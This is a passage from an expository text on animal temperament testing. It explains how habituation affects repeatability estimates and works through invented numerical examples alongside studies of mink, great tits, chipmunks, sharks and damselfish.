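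Vernouillet and Kelly also tested how four species of the crow family explored a strange room, twice, six to eight months apart. The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The time a bird took to reach its first artificial tree was repeatable in three species, with R ranging from 0.59 in scrub jays to 0.90 in magpies. The number of trees a bird visited was not significantly repeatable in any species for which they could calculate it. But each estimate came from only six to ten birds, and many of the confidence intervals ran from zero to 0.7 or higher, so some of these measures may be more repeatable than they appear.

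The researchers suggest that some measures were unrepeatable partly because the second room was less novel than the first. The average number of movements fell from 24 to 5 in pinyon jays and from 39 to 15 in nutcrackers. The second room had different curtains, but it was the same size and had artificial trees in the same positions. Both species survive the winter by remembering where they hid thousands of pine nuts, so they may have recognised the layout.

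A group's average response can stay the same when the object changes, but that isn't evidence that individuals respond consistently. In *Wild elephants vary in their attraction to novelty*, 19 elephants met both a firehose and a cattle brush, and they approached and touched the second object about as quickly as the first. Their individual scores were not significantly consistent, with an R of 0.15 for the time to approach and 0.38 for the time to touch, though moderate consistency would be easy to miss with so few animals. The elephants still contrast with the passerines tested with the feeding dish, whose average changed greatly from day to day while individual differences remained.

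### Alternate forms

A teacher who wants to retest a class sets new questions of the same difficulty, because the pupils remember the old ones. Psychologists use the term "alternate forms" for different versions of a test that they expect to measure the same trait. If a pupil who does well on one form also does well on the other, the two scores probably share a cause other than memory of particular questions.

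Noer, Needham and colleagues (2015), in *Context Matters*, applied this approach to 47 farmed mink. To limit the effects of habituation, they used four different stimuli, each in the mink's own cage and at least two days apart:

- a green cone-shaped dog toy
- a small radio-controlled car in a wire cage, which made a sudden loud noise when the mink first touched the wire
- a mirror
- an unfamiliar live male mink in a small cage attached to the outside

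Before any of these, every mink went through the whole procedure with no stimulus. A researcher shut it in its nest box for five minutes and then let it out. This dummy test made the procedure less novel, so that later scores would depend more on the stimuli. The researchers also put the toy, car and mirror in with other mink each morning before testing, so that the objects would already smell of mink when the first animal of the day met them, as they would for the rest.

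They timed how long each mink took to leave the nest box, to touch the stimulus and to handle it. From these times they calculated six shyness scores, two each for the toy and the car and one each for the mirror and the live mink. Of the 13 possible correlations between scores from different tests, four were significant, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Two were between the toy and the car (0.35 and 0.33), one was between the mirror and the live mink (0.41), and one was between the car and the live mink (0.43).

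These correlations can't come from the mink remembering a particular toy, which is the main advantage of the method. They are also modest, with one score accounting for at most about 18% of the variation in the other. Noer and colleagues concluded that shyness in mink is probably several traits, with reactions to objects partly separate from reactions to other mink.

The nine other correlations are harder to interpret. A weak correlation between two alternate forms may mean that the animals' temperaments do not last, that the scores contain a lot of error, or that the forms measure different traits. The teacher can try both exam papers on many pupils and adjust them until they are equally hard, but nobody has done this for a dog toy and a radio-controlled car. Making the stimuli very different protects against habituation, but also makes them less likely to be versions of the same test.

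The order of the tests can also make results hard to interpret. Female mink were shyer than males on one measure in the dog toy test, but not in any later test. The researchers suggest that females may be warier at first and then habituate quickly. This is plausible, but every mink was tested with the toy first, so the difference could also be specific to the toy.

### Does reusing the object change the result?

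Takola and colleagues' meta-analysis gives the broadest evidence on whether to use the same object twice. Individual consistency averaged r = 0.47 overall, 0.52 in short-term studies, which repeated the test within about a month, and 0.44 in long-term ones. Object choice (same or different), the interval between tests, and the combination of the two factors together explained only 3% of the heterogeneity, the variation among results beyond sampling error.

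The 3% is very weak evidence of how much habituation took place, because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the animals share. Every bird in a study could become less afraid of the toy by the same amount without lowering r. The figure therefore doesn't justify showing the same toy as often as is convenient.

Reusing an object may lower consistency because some animals habituate more than others, while switching objects may lower it because some animals fear bottles and others fear ducks. If the two effects are about equal, both designs will give similar average correlations, even though each has distorted the scores differently. Reusing an object could even raise consistency, for example if an animal frightened by a toy in the first test remembers the fright in the second.

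The meta-analysis also compares different studies, and researchers do not choose their designs at random. Someone who expects a species to habituate quickly may be more likely to switch objects. If those choices work well, studies that reuse an object and studies that switch will have similar results, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the choice is unimportant.

It is also unclear how evenly the studies divide between using the same object and using different ones, because the two published versions of the abstract disagree. In one version, most short-term studies used different objects, while long-term studies used the same object or different objects almost equally often. In the other, the equal split appears to apply to short-term studies, but the sentence begins with "the vast majority" and makes little sense. Most likely, a few words about long-term studies were dropped, since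 restoring them would make the two versions agree. If so, relatively few studies reused an object within a month, when habituation should be easiest to see.

The finding does support the narrower conclusion that the choice between one object and two is not the main reason results vary so widely. Takola and colleagues suspect that the cause is details of the test conditions that papers do not describe. Papers usually do describe whether there is food beside the object. Takola and colleagues recommend calling the response object neophobia when there is food or another resource nearby and object neophilia when there is none, since a hungry bird may have to pass the object to reach food, while a bird with no food nearby is free to ignore it.

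### Repeating the control as well

A bird can be consistent in a novel object test for reasons unrelated to the object. If it is always eager to eat, it will reach its dish quickly with or without a toy there. Repeating the control, in which the dish has nothing beside it, shows how consistent the bird is without the object.

Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, timed how long each of 1,439 birds from 136 species, at sites in 24 countries, took to touch familiar food with and without a novel object nearby. Repeatability was 0.52 with the object and 0.43 without it, so the birds were nearly as consistent without a new object to react to.

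One remedy is to subtract each bird's control time from its time with the object. When Miller and colleagues included ecological factors such as diet and migration in their models, repeatability was 0.61 with the object, 0.48 in the control and 0.27 for the difference between them. Difference scores have a weakness that makes such a drop likely, so the low figure is not necessarily a poor result for the trait that the test is supposed to measure.

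The invented variances below show why. Suppose that birds differ permanently in how eager they are to eat and, separately, in how much they fear new objects, and that random variation affects every score.

| Score | Variance from eagerness | Variance from fear of the object | Random variance | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| With the object | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
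| Difference | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

Subtraction removes eagerness, because it affects both scores equally. But the random variation in the two scores is unrelated, so its variance doubles instead of cancelling. R falls to 0.20 even though each bird's fear of the object is perfectly stable in this example. The real birds' figure of 0.27 is therefore compatible with strong and lasting differences in fear. However, most of the consistency in the example's novel object scores comes from eagerness, and a researcher who had not repeated the control would have attributed all of it to fear.

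Captive rooks show a similar pattern. *Seasonal changes in neophobia and its consistency in rooks* (Greggor, Jolles and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the breeding season, the repeatability of approach times was 0.28 with a novel object and 0.23 without one. Outside the breeding season, the figures were 0.15 and 0.06. Between the two seasons of one year, the birds' ranks correlated significantly without the object (0.53) but not with it (0.49). These estimates are almost the same, so the difference in significance means little.

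Repeating the control can also help identify what changed between tests. If birds reach the dish a minute sooner in the second round whether or not the toy is there, they have probably become used to the experimenter or the routine. If only their times with the toy have fallen, they have probably become used to the toy. This comparison works best when the birds are slow enough in the first control test that they could get noticeably faster.

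### Using habituation to check what a test measures

Habituation is usually a nuisance in a temperament test, but researchers studying juvenile lemon sharks in the Bahamas used it. They wanted to know what an open field test measures in an animal that has to keep swimming to avoid sinking. As Save Our Seas Magazine explains, some sharks may cover a new enclosure faster because they react differently to it, or because they are always more active. A single test can't show which explanation is right.

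*Habituation as a tool to interpret an open field test* (2015), a conference abstract, argues that if movement in the pen is a reaction to novelty, it should change over repeated visits as the dual-process theory predicts. If it is ordinary activity, there is no reason for it to change as the pen becomes familiar. The researchers tested 28 sharks six times each, every other day, and counted how many of the pen's 18 marked zones a shark entered. All the sharks habituated, so the researchers concluded that the test measured a reaction to novelty. Finger, Dhellemmes and colleagues (2016) published the work as *Rate of movement of juvenile lemon sharks in a novel open field*.

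The reasoning is sound but limited. If a shark enters 15 zones on its first visit and 10 on its last, novelty may explain the extra 5, but the remaining 10 could still be ordinary activity. Captivity could also explain the decline. The sharks lived in a holding pen throughout, and if this gradually made them less active, their scores would have fallen even in a familiar test pen. Measuring their movement in the holding pen on the same days would test this. A steady score would have been even weaker evidence, because habituation and sensitisation can cancel each other out.

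The check also reduces the novelty it is meant to detect, because each visit makes the pen more familiar. A shark's score on its sixth visit was probably closer to a measure of activity than its first score was. The repeatability of 0.24 combines early and late visits, so it does not describe reaction to novelty alone. The more exploratory sharks also habituated faster, so what the test measured changed faster for them than for the others.

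## Measuring consistency when behaviour changes between tests

The usual formula for repeatability (R) has no term for time, so it gives a value even when the animals' behaviour has changed between tests, as the lemon sharks' did.

Biro and Stamps (2015), in *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits*, point out that biologists use "repeatability" to mean both the statistic R and the extent to which differences between animals last. Researchers who calculate R usually want to know the second. The two can differ when behaviour changes between tests, and how much they differ depends on whether the animals all change in the same way.

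### When nobody changes

Suppose a group of birds takes a wariness test several times, and no bird becomes more or less wary. Each bird's scores scatter around a level of its own. In symbols:

yᵢₜ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the score of bird i in test t, and μ is the group average. The term aᵢ is the difference between the bird's own level and that average, and eᵢₜ is the effect of everything else on its score that day. The variance between individuals, V(individual), is the variance of the a values, and the residual variance, V(residual), is the variance of the e values. Agreement repeatability is the usual R, V(individual) / (V(individual) + V(residual)), calculated from this model.

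The model assumes that each bird's expected score, meaning the average it would get if the accidents of the day cancelled out, stays the same from test to test. It also assumes that the residual scatter is the same size for every bird and in every test, so it fits poorly when a group mixes steady birds with erratic ones.

Biro and Stamps simulated six individuals whose average behaviour did not change over time, and varied only the residual scatter. The differences between the individuals' averages stayed the same, but repeatability (R) fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and then 0.4 as scatter increased. Biro and Stamps add that many studies call an R of 0.4 "substantial", although individuals can be very hard to tell apart in data with so much scatter.

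### When everybody changes equally

Now suppose that every bird becomes less wary by the same amount. The lines slope downwards but stay parallel, and the model needs a term for the shared change:

yᵢₜ = μ + βt + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

The test number, t, starts from 0, and β is the change from one test to the next. Consistency repeatability is the R from this model. Its formula is the same as before, but the residual variance no longer includes the shared change.

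Suppose birds are tested twice for wariness, the variance between individuals is 9, the residual variance is 1, and every bird's wariness drops by 4 points between the tests. A bird whose underlying wariness is 3 points above the average in the first test is still 3 points above the average in the second, so the differences between birds persist.

R can be calculated from two quantities called mean squares. The between-individual mean square reflects how widely the birds' two-test averages are spread, and here it is 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. The within-individual mean square reflects how far apart each bird's two scores are. If the model leaves out time, it is 1 + 4²/2 = 9, of which 8 comes from the shared drop. If the model includes time, only the residual variance of 1 is left. With two tests per bird, R is the difference between the mean squares divided by their sum:

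Agreement repeatability = (19 − 9) / (19 + 9) = 0.36

Consistency repeatability = (19 − 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.90

The drop lowers agreement repeatability in two ways. First, it counts as random scatter within each bird, which raises the variance within individuals from 1 to 9. Second, the calculation subtracts the variance that scatter of this size would add to the birds' averages by chance, which lowers the estimated variance between individuals from 9 to 5. This subtraction is a mistake here, because a drop that every bird shares can't push their averages apart. The resulting repeatability is 5 / (5 + 9) = 0.36.

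Changing only the size of the drop gives these results:

| Drop shared by every bird (points) | Agreement repeatability | Consistency repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

If wariness dropped by 6 points between tests, a researcher who left time out of the analysis would report that it was not repeatable at all, even though the wariest birds in the first test were nearly always among the wariest in the second. The same could have happened in the feeding dish tests with passerines if the researchers had not accounted for test day.

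The scale of measurement can affect whether the lines are parallel. If habituation halves every bird's approach time, a bird that took 400 seconds speeds up by 200 seconds, while one that took 100 speeds up by only 50. These changes are equal on a logarithmic scale, so a researcher who analyses the logarithms of the times can treat the change as the same for every bird.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest checking for a shared change by calculating three common versions of R and comparing them. If all three are nearly equal, there is no sign of a shared change. If the consistency version is higher than the one they call "absolute agreement", there is a shared change, and the R from a model without time is misleading.

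In the example with a drop of 4 points, the absolute agreement version is 9 / (9 + 8 + 1) = 0.50. It differs from the agreement repeatability of 0.36 because its model includes the tests, then adds the variance between them (8) to the total. A paper that reports "agreement" may mean either figure. The absolute agreement version also makes an assumption that fits novelty tests poorly. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the model for human raters and treats them as a random selection from a larger population. A first and a second encounter with a toy are not a random selection of encounters, since only one can be the first. The 0.50 is still useful as a warning because it is so far below 0.90.

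### When individuals change differently

Birds may also habituate at different rates, as researchers have found in wild animals. The model then gives each bird a slope of its own:

yᵢₜ = μ + βt + aᵢ + bᵢt + eᵢₜ

The new term bᵢ is the difference between the bird's rate of change and the group's. Since t is 0 in the first test, aᵢ is now the difference between the bird's behaviour and the average in that test. A model with a term like bᵢ is called a random-slope model. Biologists call the line that describes one individual's behaviour across tests or conditions its reaction norm.

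In test t, a bird's expected score is aᵢ + bᵢt away from the average. The variance between individuals therefore depends on the test:

V(t) = V(intercept) + 2t·Cov + t²·V(slope)

V(intercept) is the variance between birds in the first test, and V(slope) is the variance in their rates of change. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the birds with higher first scores also have higher slopes, and negative if they have lower ones. Conditional repeatability is R at one stated test:

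R(t) = V(t) / (V(t) + V(residual))

Schielzeth and Nakagawa, in *Conditional repeatability and the variance explained by reaction norm variation*, develop this version of R for random-slope models.

Suppose that V(intercept) is 4, the covariance is 0.5, V(slope) is 1 and the residual variance is 4. In the first test, where t = 0, the variance between birds is 4 and R is 4 / 8 = 0.50. In the fourth test, where t = 3, the variance between birds is 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 and R is 16 / 20 = 0.80. R is higher in the fourth test because the birds differ more from each other. The residual variance is still 4, so the higher R does not show that individual birds became more consistent.

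However, their expected scores in those two tests correlate at only 0.69. The covariance is 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5, and dividing it by the square root of 4 × 16 gives 5.5 / 8 = 0.69. The birds' expected scores differ more in the later test, so the differences stand out better against the day-to-day scatter, but some birds have changed rank. The actual scores, which include that scatter, would correlate at only 0.43.

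The covariance has a large effect on how many birds change places. The table below varies the covariance and keeps the other three values the same.

| Covariance | R in test 1 | R in test 2 | R in test 3 | R in test 4 | Correlation between expected scores in tests 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

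With a covariance of −1, the warier birds tend to lose their wariness faster, so their lines cross those of the calmer birds, and by the fourth test the original ranking has almost disappeared. With a covariance of 2, the lines fan out without crossing, so every bird keeps its rank.

Biro and Stamps conclude that none of the three types of repeatability is a valid measure of lasting differences when slopes differ. They suggest that the range of conditional repeatabilities over the series might serve as a rough guide, with a dramatic change implying that differences have not lasted. The invented figures show that this guide can fail. In the top row, R hardly changes over the first three tests, but the birds' expected scores in the first and third tests correlate at only 0.50. In the bottom row, R changes the most, although no bird changes rank. In fairness to Biro and Stamps, the gaps between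 these birds have grown, so the differences have lasted in order but not in size.

Nakagawa and colleagues' marginalised repeatability summarises the whole series using the average variance between individuals across all the tests. In the middle row, that average is (4 + 6 + 10 + 16) / 4 = 9, so R is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69 if the shared change is left out of the total. The match with the correlation of 0.69 is a coincidence. In the top row, the same calculation gives 0.53, although the correlation between the first and last tests is 0.19.

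Researchers need different coefficients to answer different questions about the same birds. Those studying reactions to novelty need R(0), which measures how much the birds differed when they first met the toy. Those studying everyday behaviour may prefer R from a late test, when the birds have settled. The correlation between expected scores is useful for predicting which birds will still be wary next month, and V(slope) for studying habituation itself.

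Conditional repeatability in the first test, which may appeal to researchers studying novelty, depends heavily on the later tests. A bird can meet a toy for the first time only once, so nobody can measure directly how much of its first score was due to chance. The model estimates a single residual variance from the whole series and applies it to every test. If first reactions are more erratic than later ones, the estimate of 0.50 is too high.

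A researcher also has to check which test the software treats as zero. If the tests are numbered 1 to 4, the intercept variance is the variance at a "test 0" that never took place. Subtracting 1 from each number makes it the variance at the first test.

### What to count in the total

In the earlier example with two tests and a shared drop, the same scores gave three values of R. Nakagawa and colleagues explain such differences in a review (preprint 2025; *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, January 2026). R is a share of total variation, and researchers have to decide which sources of variation to include in that total.

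Consistency repeatability is an adjusted repeatability, which means it leaves a source of variation out of the total, in this case the shared change over time. Unadjusted repeatability includes that variation in the total but does not count it as a difference between individuals. In the example, the shared drop puts the average score 2 points above the overall average in the first test and 2 points below it in the second, which adds 2² = 4 to the total variance. The unadjusted repeatability is therefore 9 / (9 + 4 + 1) = 0.64.

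Nakagawa and colleagues recommend removing variation that comes from how researchers collected the data, such as a difference between two laboratories, and usually keeping variation that is part of the animals' biology. Habituation to a test could count as either. If a researcher is studying how birds differ in their fear of strange objects, it makes sense to remove the shared drop, because it is a by-product of testing the birds twice. But the drop is part of the behaviour under study if the question is how birds respond to repeated disturbance by people.

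The choice can change a result considerably. In an online supplement, Nakagawa and colleagues simulated the body lengths of 2,160 beetles from 12 populations and calculated how repeatable length was within populations. R was 0.84 when sex differences counted towards the lasting differences, and 0.45 when they counted only towards the total variation.

Researchers do not always choose deliberately which version of repeatability to report. Standard software reports the individual and residual variances but usually not the variance due to a shared effect, so dividing the individual variance by the sum of the two gives an adjusted repeatability. Nakagawa and colleagues recommend publishing every variance component, which would let readers calculate the other versions.

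They also warn that tests close together can make repeatability (R) misleadingly high. Suppose one bird's cage stands next to a noisy door during the week it takes both tests. The noise affects both scores and looks like part of the bird's temperament. Adding a time effect shared by all birds to the model does not solve this, because the noise affects only one bird. A longer gap between tests gives such temporary influences time to change, but it also gives the birds more time to mature or age.

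### How often researchers check for change

Biro and Stamps searched three behavioural journals for studies of repeatability published from 2011 to 2014. Of the 41 relevant studies, 16 (39%) tested for a shared effect of time, 6 (15%) tested whether individuals changed differently over time, and 25 tested for neither.

This may have made little difference to some of those 25. One concerned the loudness of field crickets' calls, which repeated recording may not change much, but another concerned boldness in marmots, which repeated testing may change more. The survey is also more than ten years old and covers only three journals, though good statistical advice was already available at the time. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* makes the related complaint that researchers often do not test theories about differences between individuals at that level, despite a series of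 highly cited guides to doing so.

Biro and Stamps advise choosing the type of repeatability by first testing whether slopes or residual scatter differ between individuals. If neither does, the researcher tests for a shared change over time. If there is one, consistency repeatability is appropriate. If there is none (by their criterion, p > 0.1), the researcher may drop the time term and use agreement repeatability.

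They acknowledge that a small study using this procedure can easily miss a real change. A researcher who tests 30 birds twice, finds no significant effect of time and drops the term may end up with the wrong coefficient. Keeping the term for a shared change is usually safer. If there was no such change, the two coefficients will be about equal, as they are in the first row of the table of shared drops.

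Biro and Stamps also object to deliberately leaving out known influences to report a "conservative" R. That may be enough to show that R is above zero, but it underestimates R. They argue that biologists already have plenty of evidence that behaviour is repeatable to some degree, and should now focus on measuring how repeatable it is.

### How many animals and tests

Even if no animal changes at all, estimating a repeatability (R) of 0.4 with reasonable precision takes about 500 measurements, from either 100 animals tested five times each or 250 tested twice. Biro and Stamps calculate from Bell and colleagues' data that the average study measures about 40 animals twice each, for a total of 80 measurements.

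Detecting differences in slope is harder and, according to Biro and Stamps, can take nearly 1,000 measurements, depending on the residual variance. The usual study of 30 or 40 animals therefore provides little evidence about whether slopes differ, even when it reports that they "did not differ significantly".

The number of tests per animal matters as well as the total number of tests. If a bird's wariness drops by 10 points between two tests, it may have habituated quickly, or it may have been unusually wary on the first day. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so two tests per bird leave no way to estimate the residual scatter, however many birds are tested. Without an outside estimate of the residual variance, separating slopes from scatter requires at least three tests for many of the birds.

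In a novelty test, the two designs with 500 measurements therefore suit different aims. Testing 250 birds twice keeps the scores close to the first encounter but can't show whether slopes differ between birds. Testing 100 birds five times can begin to show this, but three-fifths of the scores come from birds that have already met the object at least twice. Bell and colleagues' advice to measure more animals on fewer occasions is better suited to measuring early responses than to comparing slopes.

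### What a high consistency repeatability leaves open

A consistency repeatability of 0.90, calculated after subtracting the shared drop in scores, shows that the birds kept their places relative to one another. However, the birds already knew the toy in the second test, so their adjusted scores still do not measure their response to a new one.

*EthoCRED* includes habituation among its 29 criteria for judging the reliability of a study. Under this criterion, habituation does not by itself make a study unreliable. Researchers can account for it statistically, for example by testing how behaviour changes from trial to trial in each treatment group, or consider it when interpreting the results. However, a study counts as reliable only if the animals had enough time to recover between trials or the researchers had a good reason for retesting them quickly.

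Habituation can also distort a comparison between polluted and unpolluted animals. For example, fish in clean water and fish exposed to a drug might both wait 60 seconds before approaching an object in their first test. In the second test, the clean-water fish might wait 50 seconds and the exposed fish 30. Averaged over both tests, the exposed fish would approach 10 seconds sooner and so look bolder, although the drug did not change their first reaction. The drug may have made them habituate faster, which comparing the groups in each test separately would show.

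A high consistency repeatability in a temperament test can have several explanations. The most obvious is stable differences in how birds react to novelty. Some birds fear strange objects more than others, and repeated exposure reduces every bird's fear by a similar amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Stable differences in learning could produce the same order. Suppose two birds are equally alarmed when the toy first appears, but one needs two minutes to learn that it is harmless and the other needs eight. If the score is the time until the bird feeds, the faster learner scores as bolder in the first test. If it also remembers the toy better, it scores as bolder in the second test too. A researcher could look for this by scoring the first few seconds separately from the rest of the test. Birds that differ only in learning should react about equally at first and then diverge.

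The third possibility is past experience. A bird that met plastic objects before the study may feed quickly in every test because they were never new to it. *EthoCRED* does not require a detailed history for wild-caught animals, provided that all the treatment groups share the same background and researchers know how much the behaviour naturally varies. That is reasonable for comparing groups, since a shared background should not create a difference between them. It works much less well in a study of temperament, where differences in experience within a group can be mistaken for differences in temperament.

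More tests with the same toy would not distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that the birds will stay in the same order. Takola and colleagues' average consistency of 0.47 has the same three possible explanations. A test with a very different object is more informative. A bird that is calm only because it knows plastic toys should lose its advantage when it meets a pile of fur, but a bird that is calm about new things in general should keep it. A quick learner might also keep its advantage, so the researcher would still need to score those first few seconds.

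## When individuals habituate at different rates

Animals that habituate at different rates may change rank between tests. The times below are invented for two birds that take the same feeding test four times, and they leave out day-to-day scatter.

| Seconds to feed beside the toy | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | 300 | 220 | 140 | 60 | 180 |
| Bird B | 200 | 180 | 160 | 140 | 170 |

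Each row is one bird's reaction norm. Bird A starts out warier but speeds up by 80 seconds per test, while bird B speeds up by only 20, so their lines cross between the second and third tests. A researcher who uses only the first test will call B bolder, and one who uses only the fourth will call A bolder. Averaging all four tests makes the birds look almost identical and hides the difference in how quickly they habituate.

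The disagreement comes from ambiguity about what the test is meant to measure. An animal's temperament could be its first reaction, the level its reaction reaches once the situation is familiar, or how quickly it moves from one to the other. Measurement error can't explain the disagreement, because the example contains none.

All three could be lasting features of a bird, but the rate is the hardest to establish. A series of tests gives only one slope per bird, and a single slope can't show a lasting difference in habituation, just as a single score can't show a lasting difference in boldness. The researcher would need a second series, perhaps with a different stimulus or after a long rest, to see whether the birds that settled quickly the first time do so again.

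### Great tits whose scores spread apart

The largest study of the problem in wild animals is *Variation in personality and behavioural plasticity across four populations of the great tit Parus major*, by Dingemanse, Bouwman and colleagues (2012). They tested 1,007 birds 2,368 times and scored how much each bird moved about in an unfamiliar room. Exploration scores rose by about 7 to 10 points after the first test. Adjusted repeatability was between 0.34 and 0.42 in the four populations, so the birds also differed consistently from each other.

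The birds differed more in repeat tests than in first tests, because scores rose more for birds that had scored high at first than for those that had scored low. But the lemon sharks in the Bahamas became more alike over repeated tests, because the more exploratory sharks lost activity faster.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fanning. A bird that scores high partly by luck will usually score lower the next time, so chance alone should have made the high scorers rise less than the others.

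A more serious concern is that the scale of measurement can determine whether birds appear to habituate at different rates. If every bird's movement increased by half on a second visit, the birds that moved more on the first visit would gain more points, but all would increase by the same amount on a logarithmic scale.

Fanning also affects a common way of correcting scores. Researchers often can't retest every wild bird, so they may subtract the average rise from repeat scores to make them comparable with first scores. Suppose the average rise is 8 points, but a slow explorer goes from 5 to 9 and a fast one from 25 to 37. After the correction, their repeat scores are 1 and 29, a gap of 28 points compared with 20 in the first test. A researcher who mixes first scores with corrected repeat scores will therefore still exaggerate the differences between some birds.

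The rise was smaller when more time had passed between tests, as expected with habituation, because a habituated response recovers with rest. Edwards and colleagues go a little too far in citing this result as evidence that short intervals made the birds explore faster. Researchers can't fully control when they recapture wild birds, and a bird that returns within weeks may differ in temperament or condition from one that stays away for a year.

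Dingemanse and colleagues wrote more cautiously that experiments were still needed to confirm that differences in habituation, rather than a hidden biological factor, had produced the pattern. For example, birds in good condition might explore more at first and also improve more over the winter, whether or not anyone had tested them before. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning birds to different intervals between tests, with some birds handled equally often but kept out of the room until their final test.

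### Chipmunks that kept their places

Martin and Réale (2008), in *Temperament, risk assessment and habituation to novelty in eastern chipmunks, Tamias striatus*, looked for the same kind of difference in a wild population in Quebec and did not find it. Martin (2006), *Temperament et syndromes comportementaux dans une population sauvage de tamias rayés*, is an earlier version of the work and describes the design in detail.

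The main test used a hole-board, a variant of the open field test in which the box has four holes in its floor. The holes are there because an animal that stops to look into one is more clearly exploring than one that is just running about. Martin trapped each chipmunk within five metres of its burrow and filmed it in the box for five minutes, leaving at least ten days between tests. Of the 24 chipmunks, 18 took four to six tests each, some under the trees and some in the open, and the other six took at least two.

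He combined eight behaviours into three scores. The score for activity and exploration, which included running, climbing, rearing up and looking into holes, fell by about half a standard deviation with each further test. Differences between individuals accounted for 43% of the variation in this score, 34% in the score for emotionality, which combined slowness to enter the box with urinating and defecating, and 23% in the score for other reactions to stress.

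Martin then tested whether the model fitted better with a separate slope for each chipmunk, and it did not. For activity and exploration, the improvement in fit was almost exactly zero (p = 0.99), so the best-fitting lines were close to parallel. He concluded that the chipmunks habituated at the same speed and kept the same rank order.

The result is reassuring for this test, but the sample was small for detecting differences in slope. Even if all 24 chipmunks had taken the maximum of six tests, they would have provided only 144 measurements, and Biro and Stamps say the task can require nearly 1,000. The analysis could therefore have missed moderate differences in this population. The great tit study had more than 2,000 tests, so it could have detected differences that this one would have missed.

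Martin also held 29 chipmunks in a cloth bag for one minute at a time, an average of six times each, and recorded how long they stayed still. They became less still with repetition, again with no sign that individuals changed at different rates. Martin treats stillness as docility, but says in one place that the chipmunks became more docile and in another that they became less docile. A still chipmunk may be calm or frozen with fear, so measuring how each animal's stillness changed doesn't settle whether it was habituating.

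The chipmunks' histories differed too. Visitors to the reserve often feed them, and chipmunks with burrows more than five metres from a public trail were less active in the box than those living closer. Living near a trail may have made people and their equipment more familiar to them, but bolder chipmunks may also choose to live there.

### Differences that depend on the stimulus

An animal that habituates quickly in one test may not do so in another. Bell and Peeke (2012), in *Individual variation in habituation*, tracked how threespine sticklebacks behaved over time towards food and towards a male and a female of their own species. Individual fish differed in how they behaved towards all three, and in how quickly they habituated to the male and to the female. Average behaviour showed clear trends, but not every fish followed them.

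The sticklebacks' behaviour towards one stimulus, such as a rival, was not correlated with their behaviour towards another, such as a female, so it is risky to label a fish a fast habituator in general after watching it with one stimulus. The stimuli were food, rivals and mates, which matter to sticklebacks in ways that a plastic toy does not, so the results may be a poor guide to novel object tests.

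Selective breeding also provides evidence that animals can vary in habituation. *Co-segregation of hyperactivity, active coping styles, and cognitive dysfunction in mice* compared mice bred for high, normal and low levels of anxiety-related behaviour in five 20-minute open field tests. The high-anxiety and normal mice travelled much less as the tests went on, but two groups of low-anxiety mice did not. As a result, one low-anxiety group differed more from the high-anxiety and normal mice in the later tests than in the earlier ones, and a single test would have underestimated that difference.

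However, the low-anxiety mice were also hyperactive. They may have failed to learn that the arena was familiar, or learned it and kept running. An open field test can show habituation only if an animal's activity depends on novelty, so activity that stays constant over time can mean that the animal does not habituate or that the test is measuring something else.

### The damselfish dispute

In Biro's experiment on Ward's damselfish, startle scores from the first few tests did not predict later ones. According to Edwards and colleagues, he fitted a reaction norm to the fish and found a break point that divided the week in two, probably because the fish had by then settled into the aquarium. He recommended at least ten observations per animal so that researchers can find this point and describe the reaction norm accurately. He also warned that an average across the whole series can misrepresent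 an individual, as it does for birds A and B.

The statistical case for ten observations is strong. Suppose the two invented birds' times scatter around their lines with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and their true slopes differ by 60 seconds per test. With three tests per bird, the standard error of the difference in slopes is 40 seconds per test, so the researcher could easily miss the difference. With four tests the standard error is about 25, and with ten it is about 6.

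Habituation usually begins steeply and then levels off, so a straight line through ten tests describes the later ones well and the first ones badly. In the same example, bird A can't keep speeding up by 80 seconds per test, because its latency to feed would be negative by the fifth test. Extra tests make the slope more precise, but the slope increasingly reflects how the animal behaves after it has settled.

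Edwards and colleagues based their reply on definitions. They follow a scheme that separates five kinds of trait, three of which matter here:

- boldness is the response to a risky situation in a familiar environment
- exploration is the response to a new situation, such as a strange place or object
- activity is how much an animal moves in a familiar environment with no risk

On these definitions, Biro's movement scores changed from a measure of exploration to one of activity, which explains why the early scores did not match the later ones. The definitions do not explain as well why the early scores did not match each other. If those scores measured exploration, and exploration is a lasting trait, the fish that moved most in the first test should have tended to move most in the second and third. The fish may have been getting used to the aquarium so quickly, and at such different speeds,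 that their ranking changed even between tests only 3 to 17 hours apart. Or the early scores may have been mostly noise, in which case they are a poor measure of both exploration and activity.

The definitions also support Edwards and colleagues less well when applied to the startle test. If boldness is a response to risk in a familiar environment, the later startle scores should measure it better, because the aquarium was familiar by then. Edwards and colleagues object that the simulated attack had become familiar too.

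Repeated testing therefore made the startle test fit the definition of boldness better as the fish got used to the aquarium, but worse as they got used to the attack. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which effect was larger. They could find out by letting half the fish live in the test aquarium for a week without attacks, then testing them alongside newly arrived fish. If the settled fish were consistent from their first attack, Biro would be right that fish mainly need time to settle. If they also took several attacks to become consistent, settling into the aquarium would not be enough.

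Edwards and colleagues suggest longer gaps between tests to limit habituation. They add that testing each animal ten times is often impossible in the wild and may be harmful.

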